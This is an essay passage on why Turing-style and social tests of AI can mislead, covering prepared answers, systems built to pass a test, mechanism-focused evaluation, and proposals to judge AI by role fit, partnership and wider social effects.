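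A comment on the blog post *The flawed Turing test* suggests how to expose prepared answers. The judge asks whether a big toe or a Boeing 747 is heavier, then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier, and finally which question was more metaphorical. A program with stored answers to a million questions would need a trillion more to cover every pair. Any social test can use similar follow-up questions, such as asking a negotiator which of its last two concessions was the bigger loss.

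Shieber adds that the evidence is much stronger for the judge than for anyone who reads the transcript, because only the judge knows that nobody arranged the questions in advance or chose a subject the machine was known to handle well. This is a problem for tests that rely on recorded debates or selected conversations. Testers also have to make sure that the candidate isn't passing on someone else's answers. In an example of Block's, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which produces two excellent games but doesn't show that he can play chess.

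### Systems built to pass

*The flawed Turing test*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, bases its main argument on an imagined school inspection. The inspector is impressed by pupils' knowledge of the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, but then learns that the principal had expected these questions and that the pupils had studied nothing else for three years. They have learned something, but the inspection no longer shows that they have a good all-round education. The argument applies even if a machine doesn't use stored answers.

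Armstrong thinks that what passing a Turing test shows depends on what the developers were trying to build. If a system designed to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed, he would conclude that it was very probably intelligent or conscious, but he would not conclude this about a system designed to pass the test.

Today's language models are somewhere in between. Their developers trained them to predict text and be useful assistants, not to pass Turing tests, so a pass is stronger evidence of general intelligence than it would be for a purpose-built chatbot. But their training text contains many examples of how people talk, and Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5's persona because it had fooled people in earlier trials. DeepDebater is closer to the inspector's pupils, since its designers built it for one style of debate.

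Armstrong's remedy is to use varied, secret tests. A commenter on his post suggests testing a chatbot on calculus, a calculus program on music and a music program on conversation. Similarly, a tester could enter a negotiation agent in a debate without warning. Forward proposes a "rigged" Turing test in which an AI interrogator has to realise that both contestants are machines. A model that called everyone a machine would pass, so the tester would have to include some rounds with a real person.

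Surprise tasks can also be unfair. Others in the discussion objected that many people would fail if a tester suddenly asked them to make a video or install voice software. One warned of a "Turing Test of the gaps", in which sceptics move on to a new task whenever machines master the old one. A human baseline partly addresses both objections, because a machine's failure is informative if most people cope with the same surprise. Testers can also address the second objection by deciding before the test how many tasks a machine must pass.

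### Looking at how the answer was reached

Varied tests still measure only behaviour. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that this limits what even high scores can show about intelligence. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, he calls for researchers to study the mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. For example, two models might propose the same deal in a negotiation, one because it has worked out what its counterpart needs and the other because the deal resembles thousands in its training data. They would score the same until they met a counterpart with unusual needs.

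The Cambridge report also recommends testing how a system reaches its answers instead of how persuasive it is. Villegas Moreno and colleagues suggest measuring how long a system takes on different problems, how its accuracy changes when it has to work faster, and which mistakes tend to occur together. These patterns may help show whether it reasoned, retrieved an answer or guessed. They also propose tests in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment with limited resources and work out what causes what.

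Some of the suggested measures come from human psychology, such as the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. A machine that lacks this weakness isn't less intelligent for it. Evidence about how a system reaches its answers is more useful for predicting where it will fail. A social tester could gather this evidence by changing one fact, such as the counterpart's deadline, and checking whether the candidate's strategy changes sensibly.

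### A different aim

Some researchers think that measuring machines against human intelligence is the wrong goal. José Hernández-Orallo had already argued in Hernández-Orallo, *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, that people should stop being both the model for machines to imitate and the judges of whether they succeed. In August 2026 he, Katherine Collins and colleagues proposed a broader change in *Science*. As CHIA's summary explains, they would evaluate AI from three standpoints:

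- *Diversity* is whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.
- *Partnership* is whether working with it empowers people, or makes them dependent and less skilled.
- *Systemicity* is whether its use benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

This approach avoids having to decide whether a good negotiator that reveals secrets is more or less intelligent than a discreet but mediocre one. An employer can choose the one that suits the job. But the question of general intelligence still matters to someone deciding how much to trust a system with unforeseen problems, because they need to know how far its abilities extend beyond the tasks in the test.

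On this view, social tests would still be useful, but testers would interpret the scores differently. To capture diversity, they would report separate scores, including how often the candidate failed badly. The Cambridge report also calls for "persuasion audits", which treat a system's ability to change people's minds as a possible danger. An AI that outperforms champion debaters would shift attitudes by the same amount in an audit as in a contest, but in an audit the result might be a reason to restrict it.

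To test how well an AI works as a partner, researchers would need to measure the user as well as the machine. They could have people negotiate alone, give half of them an AI assistant for several months, and then have everyone negotiate alone again. If the people with assistants improved less than the others, the AI might have weakened their skills even while winning them better deals. None of the contests described so far could detect this, because they ended with the conversation.

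Testing systemicity means looking beyond how each person does. In Anthropic's simulated markets, people with the stronger model paid less as buyers and received more as sellers, but much of that gain came at the other person's expense. If everyone bought a stronger agent, those gains could cancel out while everyone paid for the upgrade. To find out whether better agents make people better off overall, testers would have to compare whole markets, measuring the total value of the deals, the cost of the agents and how the gains were shared.
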